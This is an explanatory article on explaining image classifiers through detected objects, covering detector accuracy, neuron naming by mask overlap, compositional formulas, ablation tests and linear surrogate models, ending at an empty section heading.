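# Explaining image classifiers in terms of the objects that detectors find

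## What it means to explain a classifier by the objects in the image

An image classifier is a model that takes a picture and gives a score to each name on a fixed list. For a scene classifier, the names are places such as bedroom, kitchen and airport terminal. If the picture shows a room with a double bed, two pillows and a lamp, the classifier will probably give "bedroom" the highest score. It doesn't give a reason, because the model consists of millions of numbers and none of them is labelled "bed". Explaining the classifier by objects means giving a reason that names objects, for example that the score for "bedroom" is high because there is a bed in the picture, and that a sink would have lowered it.

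A more familiar kind of explanation is the heatmap, a copy of the photograph in which colour marks how strongly each region affects the score. Suppose the heatmap for "bedroom" is brightest over the lower middle of the picture, where the bed stands. The reader still has to guess what in that region drives the score, because the map could look the same whether it is the bed, the striped blanket, the wooden frame or just a big pale rectangle. A heatmap also can't easily show that something is missing, though the lack of a sink may well help to tell a bedroom from a bathroom. An explanation in terms of objects names the object, can mention absences, and can cover ten thousand photographs as easily as one. However, it depends on a detector to identify the objects in each photograph, and the detector can be wrong.

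### From pixels to a list of objects

An object detector takes an image and returns boxes, each with a name and a confidence between 0 and 1. A conventional detector can return only the names it was trained on, such as the 80 everyday categories of COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Scene parsing, also called semantic segmentation, labels every pixel with the name of the thing it belongs to. It works better for walls, floors and sky, which have no sensible box, but it loses counts because two touching pillows become a single patch of "pillow". An open-vocabulary detector also takes text and searches the image for the objects the text names, including objects it had no labelled examples of.

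For the bedroom photograph, 640 pixels wide and 480 high, a detector might return this (the numbers are invented):

| Name | Confidence | Box (left, top, right, bottom) |
|---|---|---|
| bed | 0.94 | 120, 210, 520, 450 |
| pillow | 0.88 | 150, 220, 250, 270 |
| pillow | 0.81 | 270, 220, 370, 270 |
| lamp | 0.62 | 40, 150, 95, 260 |
| television | 0.31 | 560, 160, 630, 220 |

Somebody now has to choose a confidence threshold, below which boxes do not count. The television is dropped at a threshold of 0.5 but kept at 0.3. Simple arithmetic then turns the remaining boxes into symbols. With the threshold at 0.5, bed, pillow and lamp are present, television is absent, and the pillow count is two. The bed's box covers 400 × 240 = 96,000 of the picture's 307,200 pixels, or 31% (a mask, which follows the outline, would give a smaller and more accurate figure). Both pillow boxes lie inside the bed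 box, so a rule can produce "pillow on bed", and the lamp's box ends before the bed's begins, which gives "lamp left of bed". Such rules use positions in the flat picture, not in the room, so a suitcase standing in front of the bed would also count as "on bed".

"Absent" here means only that no box with that name scored above the threshold. An object that is not on the list gets no symbol.

Precision and recall measure how good the symbols are. Suppose 40 of 100 photographs contain a lamp, and a detector reports a lamp in 35 photographs, correctly in 28. Its precision, the share of its reports that are true, is 28/35 = 80%. Its recall, the share of real lamps it finds, is 28/40 = 70%. With a higher threshold, it might report only 20 lamps, 19 of them real, which would raise precision to 95% and lower recall to 47.5%. Neither measure uses the photographs in which the detector correctly reports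 no lamp. Specificity, the share of photographs without a lamp in which the detector reports none, does use them, and is 53/60 = 88% at the lower threshold.

Specificity matters a great deal here because explaining a classifier usually means checking every photograph for the same long list of objects, most of which will be absent. If the list has 150 objects and ten are present, a labeller that finds 90% of the objects present and wrongly reports 5% of the absent ones will return nine objects that are in the photograph and seven that are not.

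### How good the labellers are in 2026

Meta's SAM 3 (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) is the specialist model that researchers now commonly use or try to beat. It takes a short noun phrase and returns a mask for every matching object. A separate component, the presence head, estimates the probability that the object is in the image at all. The model multiplies that probability by each candidate's own score, and in the paper's tests a candidate counts if the product is above 0.5. Meta released a successor, SAM 3.1, in March 2026, but its main change is faster tracking of many objects in video, which matters little for still photographs.

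To measure the yes-or-no part ("is it in the picture?"), Carion and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines true and false positives (TP, FP) with true and false negatives (TN, FN):

$$\frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

A perfect labeller scores 1 and a guessing one about 0. The lamp detector above, at its lower threshold, scores 0.60. On SA-Co/Gold, a benchmark in which 84% of the image–phrase pairs name something absent, Carion and colleagues report:

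| Labeller | Presence score | Mask score when the object is present (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 77.0 |
| SAM 3 | 0.82 | 66.1 |
| OWLv2 (version partly trained on LVIS) | 0.57 | 42.0 |
| DINO-X | 0.38 | 55.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 46.1 |
| LLMDet-L | 0.21 | 27.3 |
| Grounding DINO (smallest version) | 0.15 | 16.2 |

The human score is below 1 because people disagree about what a phrase covers, so some apparent labelling errors are differences in interpretation. SAM 3's lead over the other models is also somewhat suspect, because its builders made the benchmark and trained the model on data from the same pipeline.

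SAM 3 and OWLv2 scored closer together on a harder, independent test. In *From Pixels to Concepts*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited photographs to suggest a false name, for example by putting a teddy bear in the snow and asking for a "polar bear". SAM 3 accepted 21.2% of the false names and OWLv2, with an older model drawing its masks, accepted 23.6%; their presence scores were 0.59 and 0.56. Grounded SAM 2, which couples a detector to a mask generator, accepted 94.5%. SAM 3's mistakes were concentrated in objects remade in another material, such as an aeroplane made of cloud, where it accepted the original name 66.3% of the time. Many bedrooms have a picture of a boat on the wall, and SAM 3 may similarly accept the picture as a boat.

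SAM 3 is no longer clearly ahead of general-purpose models. In *LLMSeg*, Hamdi (2026) had Gemini-3.7-Flash find objects and trace their outlines as curves, with no component trained for segmentation, and found the results competitive with SAM 3 and often better. The method can take up to 18 calls to the model per query, which adds up to a lot of calls when searching ten thousand images for 150 names. Older detectors are still widely used and tend to miss objects rather than report ones that aren't there. On LVIS, a benchmark with about 1,200 categories, *GroundAnything* (2026) reports a precision of 82.6% and a recall of 52.6% for Grounding DINO, counting a box as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the area the two cover together. Naming every pixel from a long list is harder still. On a version of the scene-parsing dataset ADE20K with 847 names, SAM 3 reaches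 a mean overlap of only 13.8%, though this is higher than the score of the earlier specialist model it was compared with.

Benchmark precision can hide how often a detector reports objects that are not there. Ruis, Burghouts and Kuijf (2026), in *Fantastic Tractor-Dogs and How Not to Find Them with Open-Vocabulary Detectors*, point out that nearly every image in COCO and LVIS contains at least one of the objects the detector is asked to find. When they asked only for objects known to be absent, one version of LLMDet averaged 2.4 false boxes for each pair of image and object name at a threshold of 0.25. Grounding DINO reported a tractor with high confidence in a photograph of a golden retriever.

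They attribute these false detections to how such detectors mix text with image. Each region of the image draws information from the words in the prompt, in proportions that must add up to one. If "tractor" is the only word, every region draws on it, even the one showing a dog. Adding "grass" to the prompt usually removes the false tractor detection. Meaningless filler tokens also help, because they give the regions something else to draw from. Detectors that keep text and image separate until a final comparison, such as OWLv2, make this error much less.

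The label a detector gives one object can depend on which other objects are on the list. In *The Cost of Omission*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prompted a large version of Grounding DINO with eight of COCO's 80 categories at a time. The detector gave one of those eight names to 52% of the objects from categories not on the list. For example, it labelled a vase a "bowl". Adding the names of other objects in the picture recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the detector was not allowed to report them, while adding the same number of absent names had almost no effect. So dropping "vase" from the list because it seems irrelevant to an explanation can change which photographs the detector reports as containing a bowl.

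SAM 3's results suggest that training on more absent objects can greatly reduce the problem. In a smaller training run, adding 30 phrases per image that named plausible but absent objects raised the presence score from 0.44 to 0.68. The presence head raised it by 0.05 in a separate comparison. Ruis and colleagues doubt that such training can solve the problem completely, because there are so many combinations of image and name.

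Even so, small error rates add up over many images. Paul, Butani and Martinson (2026), in *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory*, ran SAM 3 over all the stored images of eight apartments, with 100 to 1,000 images and 100 queries for each apartment. Precision was 80.6%, recall 72.5% and specificity 67.6%, so for about a third of the absent objects SAM 3 reported a find somewhere in the apartment. The error rate for a single photograph must be far lower, since one false box among hundreds of images was enough to count. But an explanation also rests on hundreds or thousands of images, and for a rare object a few false finds may outnumber the real ones. Recall also depended on the wording of the query. It was 92% for short names such as "microwave" and dropped sharply for descriptions such as "backpack by the couch".

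### The classifier, the labeller and the explanation

An explanation of this kind connects a classifier's scores to labels for what the images contain. The classifier is the model under study. It computes its scores from pixels, usually without using object labels (concept bottleneck models are the exception, since they compute their answer from such labels). The labeller can be a person, a detector, a scene parser or a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures in text. Its vocabulary consists of concepts, which are named things that people can recognise in an image, such as objects, parts, colours or textures. A concept label records whether a concept is present or absent. Typically, a researcher runs the classifier on a set of labelled pictures, called probe images, and looks for a pattern between the labels and the scores.

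People often confuse label accuracy with faithfulness. Label accuracy is whether the labels are true of the image, and checking it requires human annotations but not the classifier. Faithfulness is whether the explanation is true of the classifier. Checking it requires finding out what the classifier's output depends on, for instance by changing the image and running the classifier again. A detector's 95% precision is evidence of label accuracy, but not of faithfulness.

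Suppose the classifier responds to patterned cloth. Beds in photographs usually have patterned covers, so the label "bed" will correlate with a high "bedroom" score even if every label is correct. The explanation that the bed caused the high score will then look well supported, but it is false. The classifier would give a bare mattress a low score, and it might classify a dining table under a flowered cloth as a bedroom.

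Now suppose instead that the classifier does depend on beds, and painting out the bed makes the bedroom score drop sharply in photograph after photograph. The labeller mistakes a low futon for a sofa and reports no bed. The labels for that picture are wrong, but it is still true that the classifier's bedroom score depends on whether there is a bed. A researcher who has only the labels might not discover this, because enough mistakes will also distort the pattern between labels and scores, especially if they are correlated with something else in the image, as when the labeller reports a "boat" wherever there is water.

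### Datasets and an earlier method

Four image collections recur in this research. Places365 has about 1.8 million training photographs sorted into 365 kinds of scene, and many of the classifiers studied were trained on it. ADE20K has more than 20,000 images in which people outlined and named the objects and many of their parts. Broden combines ADE20K with several other collections and has about 63,000 images, with labels for about 1,200 concepts, including materials, textures and colours. CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 312 yes-or-no attributes such as bill shape and wing colour.

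Explaining a classifier through named concepts predates good open-vocabulary detectors. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues at Google published TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. The user collects some images that show a concept, such as stripes, and some random ones. The method runs both sets through the network, records the activity of one internal layer, and fits a linear boundary between the two. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped images. For each image of a class, such as zebra, the method then tests whether shifting the layer's activity slightly in that direction would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images for which it would. Repeating the procedure with different random images shows whether the result could be due to chance. TCAV needs example images for each concept,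 but no boxes or labels on the zebra photographs themselves. It doesn't show whether a particular photograph contains the concept, or how much of it.

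## Naming the neurons of a scene classifier by the objects they respond to

While TCAV measures the effect of a chosen concept on a class, another approach starts from a single neuron in the classifier and looks for the object it responds to. In a convolutional network, the kind most of these studies use, a neuron (or unit) is a filter that produces a grid of activations, one number for each region of the image. If the activations are consistently high on beds across many photographs, "bed" is a reasonable name for the neuron, even though the network was trained only with scene labels.

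### Scoring a name by its overlap

Finding the name takes four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the probe images and record the neuron's activations for each one.
2. Pick a threshold that only a small share of the activations exceed, commonly the top 0.5%. The neuron "fires" wherever its activation is above the threshold.
3. Enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph and lay it over the masks of the bed, the lamp and so on.
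4. Score every name on the list by intersection over union (IoU), and give the neuron the name with the highest score.

IoU is the area where the neuron fires on the object, divided by the area covered by the firing, the object, or both. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Here is the bedroom photograph as a grid of 24 cells, with invented activations. The bed covers the cells in bold.

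| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.1 | **2.4** | **2.6** | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | **2.2** | **3.5** | **3.1** | **1.2** | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2.3 | **1.0** | **2.1** | **1.4** | **0.8** | 0.0 |

With a threshold of 2.0, the neuron fires in seven cells. Six are on the bed and one (A4) is on the floor. The bed covers ten cells, so the union is 7 + 10 − 6 = 11 cells and the IoU for "bed" is 6/11 = 0.55. If a separate mask marks pillows in C2 and D2, the IoU for "pillow" is only 2/7 = 0.29.

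Now suppose the labeller cuts off the foot of the bed, so that the mask loses row 4. The neuron's activations don't change, but the IoU becomes 5/(7 + 6 − 5) = 0.63. The worse mask scores higher because the neuron was inactive in most of the lost cells. Other mistakes change the neuron's name. If the labeller mistakes the left part of the bed (columns B and C) for a sofa, "sofa" scores 4/8 = 0.50 and "bed" only 2/10 = 0.20, so the method names the neuron "sofa".

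A real score pools all the probe images before dividing:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the set of pixels in image $x$ where neuron $k$ fires, and $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels with the label $c$. If a second photograph has a bed covering nine cells and the neuron doesn't fire at all, the score for "bed" drops from 0.55 to 6/20 = 0.30. Real scores are usually below 0.1, partly because the threshold lets each neuron fire on so few pixels. A neuron that fires on 0.5% of all pixels, all on an object that covers 5%, scores only 0.10.

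Mask errors seem to rarely raise the score. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests how various scores change when concept labels are missing or extra, using a ResNet18 (a common convolutional network) trained on Places365. In the network's last block of convolutional layers, IoU fell in 99.8% of cases when labels were missing and in every case when there were extra labels. Plain accuracy never fell when labels were missing, which makes it a poor score for this purpose. IoU was less reliable in the network's final layer, where missing labels lowered it in only 57% of cases.

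### From Network Dissection to logical formulas

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) introduced this procedure, using the human-labelled images of Broden. It counted a neuron as a detector for a concept if its IoU was above 0.04. Because this threshold is low, raters also judged whether the names fitted the image patches on which each neuron was most active. For the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early classifier, they accepted 71% of the names, compared with 91% of descriptions that other people had written. For the first layer, they accepted 37% of the names, because Broden had few suitable ones for the simple patterns found there, and 82% of the descriptions. Both comparisons exclude neurons that people couldn't make sense of.

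The same team tested whether it makes sense to name single neurons. They mixed the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with a random rotation, which preserves all the information a classifier needs. The number of distinct concepts with a matching neuron fell by 80%, so random mixtures of neurons are much harder to name than single neurons.

Relying on human-made masks limits the method to the few collections that have them. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, instead used a scene parser trained on ADE20K, which let them probe a Places365 classifier with Places365's own photographs. Among the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer, they found matches for 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The parser was not very accurate, with a mean IoU of 23.4% on objects, but at least one name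 still agreed well with independent labels. The "airplane" neuron had an IoU of only 0.09, yet thresholding its activation separated aircraft from other things in ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled by object, with 85.6% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups).

A single name can also be misleading when a neuron responds to several things. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) therefore joins names with AND, OR and NOT. In a ResNet18 trained on Places365, the best single name for one neuron was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts, including baseball field, tennis court and volleyball court but excluding football field, raised the IoU to 0.17. The neuron apparently responds to sports grounds in general. Another neuron's formula was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

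There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search, which keeps the ten best formulas so far, extends each by one concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats. Mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single names to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Some of that increase means little, because a search allowed more concepts can always keep the shorter formula and has more chances to fit coincidences in the images. Mu and Andreas also read the formulas for 128 neurons and judged that 69% described a meaningful combination, while 31% included unrelated things. In some formulas, the concepts looked unrelated only because Broden has no label for what they share. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" described vertical rails.

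Beam search can also miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, built a search that provably finds it. For formulas of three concepts, using Broden's overlapping labels, beam search and the optimal search gave different answers for 9% of the neurons tested in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. The gain in IoU was small (from 0.073 to 0.077 for the ResNet neurons that differed), but the meaning could change. Beam search described one neuron as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but no image contained a ball pit in a dining room. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", with the same IoU.

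The explanations so far describe only a neuron's highest activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, found that the network also uses lower activations in its decisions. They clustered each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges and searched for a formula for each range. The lowest ranges often produce the same default formula for many neurons, which suggests that those activations don't match anything in particular.

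### Replacing human masks with an open-vocabulary segmenter

The 2020 scene parser still had a fixed vocabulary. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) removed that limit by taking the masks from CAT-Seg, an open-vocabulary segmenter. CAT-Seg scores every name at every pixel and assigns the pixel to the highest-scoring one. The rest of the procedure follows the 2023 method, with five activation ranges and formulas of up to three concepts.

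Their first experiment covers 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on Places365, with ADE20K's validation images as probes. These images have human masks, which can be compared directly with CAT-Seg's. CAT-Seg received the same list of names that the human annotators had used. A third set of masks came from Mask2Former, a segmenter limited to the names in COCO. The table gives the mean IoU for each range and the share of explanation labels that the human masks and CAT-Seg's masks had in common.

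| Activation range | Human masks | Mask2Former | CAT-Seg | Labels shared, human and CAT-Seg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.219 | 0.215 | 0.212 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.105 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 70% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.079 | 56% |

La Rosa and Gilpin conclude that replacing people's masks with a model's does not noticeably degrade the explanations. The IoU columns are weaker evidence for this than they look, because each explanation is scored against the masks that produced it. CAT-Seg's 0.079 in the top range means that the neurons overlap slightly better with CAT-Seg's masks than with people's, but CAT-Seg's masks could still be wrong. For example, if the segmenter and the classifier both confuse the same two objects, the shared mistake would raise the score.

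The result does not depend much on the choice of segmenter, as four others scored between 0.064 and 0.082 in the top range. The list of names seems to matter more. When the same researchers probed 50 neurons with Pascal VOC, which has only 20 object names, CAT-Seg scored 0.051 in the top range and the human masks scored 0.077. One likely reason is that people left most of each picture unlabelled, while CAT-Seg had to give every pixel one of the available names.

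The second experiment is closer to the intended use because no suitable human masks existed. It covers 2,048 neurons of a ResNet50 that identifies bird species, with CUB photographs as probes. La Rosa and Gilpin gave CAT-Seg lists of species, colours, shapes and body parts based on CUB's annotation categories, plus ADE20K's names for backgrounds. The human masks had to come from ADE20K's photographs instead.

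| Activation range | Human masks (ADE20K photographs) | Mask2Former | CAT-Seg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.248 | 0.388 | 0.357 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.170 | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 0.147 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.091 | 0.113 |
| 5 (highest) | 0.052 | 0.029 | 0.077 |

Mask2Former does well in the low ranges but badly in the top one, where labels such as "bird", "water" and "sky" are too broad. Its top-range explanations cover 67% of the neurons' firing area, but the neurons fire on only 3% of the area that the explanations name. For a neuron that fires on wings, for example, the label "bird" also covers the rest of the bird. With the ADE20K photographs as probe images, some neurons of this bird classifier matched "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22, so the choice of probe images can change a neuron's name completely.

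In a user study, 100 people recruited online for their experience with AI evaluation tasks saw image regions where a neuron fired in its top range. They rated how many of the concepts in the explanation were aligned (visible in those regions), precise (at the right level of detail) and relevant (useful for telling the classes apart), from 1 for none to 5 for all. The results exclude three participants who finished too quickly.

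| Classifier and masks | Aligned | Precise | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, human | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Scenes, Mask2Former | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Scenes, CAT-Seg | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
| Birds, human (ADE20K photographs) | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Birds, Mask2Former | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Birds, CAT-Seg | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

The large difference is in relevance for the bird classifier, and much of it probably comes from the list of names. An explanation that mentions a blue wing will look more relevant to bird identification than one that can only mention a bird or a pool table. The smaller differences deserve little weight because each average in the table rests on about seven neurons. The study had 60 questions per classifier, spread over three methods and three ratings, and each question used a different neuron, so no participant compared two explanations of the same neuron.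 Participants were also reluctant to give "bird" a low rating for a bird photograph, even when the neuron fired only on the head.

### Why the two kinds of mask give different names

In the scene experiment, the neurons, photographs and list of names were the same for both kinds of mask, so the differences in the last column of the first table come from the masks. The high agreement in the lowest ranges is not very informative, because many neurons get the same default formula there. In range 1, for instance, the main difference was that neurons got "building" with human masks and "person" with CAT-Seg's. For finding out what the neurons respond to, the 56% agreement in the top range matters most, because the more specific names appear there. Almost half the labels in that range depend on whether people or CAT-Seg drew the masks.

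Some of the differences are labelling errors. For example, CAT-Seg often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. La Rosa and Gilpin say that such errors are easy to spot by looking at the images behind an explanation. That's true of the tanks, but a reader who sees only the formula has no reason to suspect a mistake.

Near-synonyms are more common. One neuron was "cdplayer" with human masks and "videoplayer" with CAT-Seg's, and both names probably refer to the same kind of box under a television. To measure how often this happens, the authors used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to merge differing names into a more general one where a sensible one existed. After three rounds, ADE20K's 150 names were down to 101. Merging could account for only 4% of the concepts. A further 8% were pairs that appeared together in more than 75% of the relevant images, such as "mountain" and "hill",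 where annotator and model seem to draw the line in different places. Another 17% appeared together in more than half of the images, and 19% seldom or never did. (These shares add up to 48%, slightly more than the 44% of labels that differ, so the two counts must have been made on different bases.)

WordNet also did not group some obvious pairs, including "cushion" and "pillow". Guan, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge-Aware Neuron Interpretation for Scene Classification*, had earlier merged names such as "armchair" and "chair" by their closeness in ConceptNet, a database of everyday associations, and reported that this improved the neuron explanations. If the classifier treats two merged objects differently, the explanation can no longer show the difference.

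The 19% that rarely appear together are harder to repair. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute many of them to concepts missing from the list. When no name on the list fits what a neuron responds to, each kind of mask leads to a different ill-fitting name. In one of their examples, the neuron seems to respond to a visual pattern that several unrelated objects share. CAT-Seg helps little with patterns even if the user adds their names, because its training used phrases suited to objects, such as "a photo of a chair".

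Objects missing from the list of names are easier to add when the masks are generated than when people draw them. One neuron's explanation was a set of synonyms for "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093, but in the photographs the neuron seemed to respond to shops and shop windows, which weren't on the list. The authors added names for them, generated new masks and repeated the search. The new names entered the explanation and the IoU rose. With human masks, someone would have had to go back through the photographs and outline every shop.

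The user edits only the list of names, so the search will discard a name that overlaps poorly. La Rosa and Gilpin argue that this keeps the explanation faithful to the neuron, and it does keep people from writing in the answer they want. However, a rise in IoU is weak evidence that a new name is right, since a search with more names to choose from will usually find a higher score. Testing the revised explanation on photographs not used in the revision would be more convincing.

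Adding a name can also change the masks of other objects, as it did when Zhang and colleagues changed the list they gave to Grounding DINO. CAT-Seg assigns every pixel to some name, so any pixels it assigns to a new name come from the old ones. In these experiments, this mainly affected the concepts that followed AND NOT. The authors recommend separate lists for different levels of detail, because if "animal" and "cat" are on the same list, the segmenter has to choose between two correct answers. For the bird classifier, they added "background" and "other" to each list for pixels that fitted no other name, and found that "bird's wing" gave better masks than "wing".

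### What overlap proves, and what removing neurons adds

A high IoU shows that, in the probe images, a neuron tends to fire where the masks mark an object. It doesn't show that the classifier's answer depends on the neuron. Later layers might give a "bed" neuron almost no weight when they compute the score for "bedroom", or they might rely on it for something unexpected, such as ruling out "office". Mu and Andreas warn against treating these explanations as proof of causation.

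One way to find out is to switch the neuron off. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) defines the class accuracy drop as the loss of accuracy on one class when a single neuron is removed. In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues set neurons to zero without retraining the network, and measured how well it could still tell one kind of scene from all the others, with chance at 50%. For "ski resort" the accuracy was:

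| Neurons left in the last convolutional layer | Accuracy on "ski resort" |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% |

The four neurons that did the most damage when removed were named snow, mountain, house and tree. Removing the top 20 only lowered accuracy over all 365 scenes from 53.3% to 52.6%. The pattern was similar for other scenes. On average, removing a class's 20 most important neurons lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0%. This is much better evidence than overlap that the classifier uses these neurons, and that it uses different ones for different scenes.

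Removing neurons still gives evidence about neurons, not about objects. Bau and colleagues ranked the neurons by how much damage removing them did, then looked at their names. Snow and mountains are plausible for a ski resort, but removing the "snow" neuron removes everything it responds to, which may include white walls or an overcast sky. With IoU scores around 0.1, much of what a neuron responds to could be something other than the object it is named after.

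A small effect is also hard to interpret, because several neurons may respond to the same object. In Mu and Andreas's network, "bed" was the best single name for ten neurons and "pool table" for fifteen. If removing one "bed" neuron changes nothing, the other nine may have compensated. Even if removing all ten lowered the bedroom score sharply, the classifier could be depending on the pillows, because longer formulas described four of the network's neurons as "pillow OR (bed AND bedroom)".

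A more direct test is to predict from a neuron's name how a change to the picture will alter the answer. Mu and Andreas tried this with a few hand-picked examples. A neuron for water that isn't blue contributed strongly to "swimming hole", so they coloured the water blue in a photograph of a swimming hole, and several networks changed their answer to "grotto". Another neuron contributed to "clean room" and also responded to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the network they had studied changed its answer from "corridor" to "clean room", but other networks did not.

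## Predicting a scene classifier's output from a list of objects

A surrogate is a simple model that predicts a classifier's answer from the objects in a photograph. Unlike the names of neurons, it does not describe what happens inside the classifier. To build one, a researcher runs the classifier on photographs with labelled objects, records its answers, and fits the surrogate to predict those answers from the object labels. Because the surrogate is fitted to the classifier's answers rather than the true scenes, a good one also answers "bedroom" when the classifier calls a hospital ward a bedroom.

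In *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) predicted the output of a ResNet18 trained on Places365 from a list of the objects in each image. They used 11,839 images from ADE20K to fit the surrogate, 3,947 to choose its settings and 3,947 to test it. The list covered the 112 objects and parts that appear in at least 150 of the fitting images. People had labelled these objects and parts in the images, so the results don't include the errors a detector would add.

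### Fitting the surrogate

The surrogate is linear. For each possible answer, it adds up the weights of the objects present and then picks the answer with the highest total. Fitting it means finding the weights $W_A$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \text{CE}\big(\hat{y}_i,\; W_A^\top A(x_i)\big) + \lambda \lVert W_A \rVert_1$$

Here $A(x_i)$ is the list of 112 ones and zeros for photograph $x_i$, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the classifier's output. The cross-entropy, CE, is small when the surrogate assigns that output a high probability. The second term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. Each unit of weight adds the same amount to the penalty, so if an object barely improves the predictions, its best weight is exactly zero. A larger $\lambda$ makes the explanation shorter, but the surrogate usually agrees less with the classifier.

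In the simplest test, Ramaswamy and colleagues grouped the 365 scenes into indoor and outdoor. Only six objects kept a weight:

| Object | Weight (positive means outdoor) |
|---|---|
| sky | +2.14 |
| tree | +1.44 |
| building | +0.87 |
| ceiling | −0.61 |
| wall | −1.32 |
| floor | −1.59 |

A kitchen with a view of the sky has the labels sky, floor, wall and ceiling, whose weights add up to 2.14 − 1.59 − 1.32 − 0.61 = −1.38 (leaving out the model's constant term), so the surrogate predicts "indoor". A street with sky, trees and buildings gets +4.45. The weights are on a logarithmic scale, so the label "sky" multiplies the surrogate's odds of "outdoor" by $e^{2.14}$, or about 8.5, if the other labels stay the same. This factor compares photographs with and without the label, and doesn't measure what would happen if someone painted sky into a picture.

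A weight of zero doesn't mean that the classifier ignores the object either. Lamps are common where there are ceilings, so once "ceiling" has a weight, adding "lamp" may improve the prediction too little to offset the penalty for another nonzero weight.

### How much agreement is possible

A linear model using the six objects reproduced 95.7% of the classifier's indoor/outdoor answers. Even with the best possible inputs, such a model would make some mistakes, because the classifier learned from Places365 and the model has to learn the classifier's behaviour from a smaller, different collection of photographs. To estimate how well a linear model could do, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a second one to the classifier's own features (the numbers that enter its last layer) instead of the object labels. It reproduced 97.7% of the answers, which they treat as the upper bound. This isn't a strict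 limit, since more photographs would probably raise it, but it suggests that the six objects leave little unexplained.

The 95.7% is still less impressive than it looks, because telling indoors from outdoors is easy. If a surrogate gave the true answer for 96% of photographs and a classifier for 97%, they would have to agree on at least 93%, whatever the classifier relied on. The photographs that the classifier gets wrong are a better test of the surrogate. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found a related problem in networks that predict quantities. A surrogate can match a network closely and still miss whatever makes the network more accurate than a simple model.

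The surrogate did much worse with 16 groups of scenes. It used 29 objects and reproduced 46.2% of the classifier's answers, against an upper bound of 78.0%. The true positive rate in this table is the share of the classifier's answers for a group that the surrogate reproduced. The objects listed can raise or lower the group's score.

| Scene group | Most important objects | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
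| Home or hotel | bed, sky, sink, person, tree | 99.0% |
| Commercial buildings, towns | building, skyscraper, wall, floor, sidewalk | 93.5% |
| Water, ice, snow | wall, building, floor, mountain, road | 60.6% |
| Forest, field, jungle | wall, floor, building, tree, road | 40.2% |
| Workplace | sky, tree, bed, building | 14.2% |
| Shopping, dining | sky, shelf, person, tree, windowpane | 12.4% |
| Mountains, desert, sky | wall, mountain, building | 0.0% |

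Six other groups also scored zero, including indoor transport and indoor sports. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that this is because ADE20K has many more photographs of homes than of most other scenes. That would also make the 99% for homes less remarkable. A true positive rate doesn't count false positives, so a surrogate that predicted "home or hotel" for nearly every indoor photograph would get almost the same score. The low rates for the other indoor groups suggest that this surrogate often made that prediction for them.

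The surrogate's weights look reasonable even for the groups where it reproduced none of the classifier's answers. For example, sky lowers the score for indoor transport, which is one of these groups. A sensible-looking weight is therefore poor evidence of what leads the classifier to answer "indoor transport".

With all 365 scenes as possible answers, the classifier chose 121 of them more than 25 times each in ADE20K. For 46 of these scenes, the surrogate never reproduced the classifier's answer. It reproduced more than 80% of the answers for only eight scenes: home office, bedroom, kitchen, dining room, bathroom, highway, street and skyscraper. Most of these eight have distinctive contents that the labels cover.

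### Filling the gap with unnamed directions

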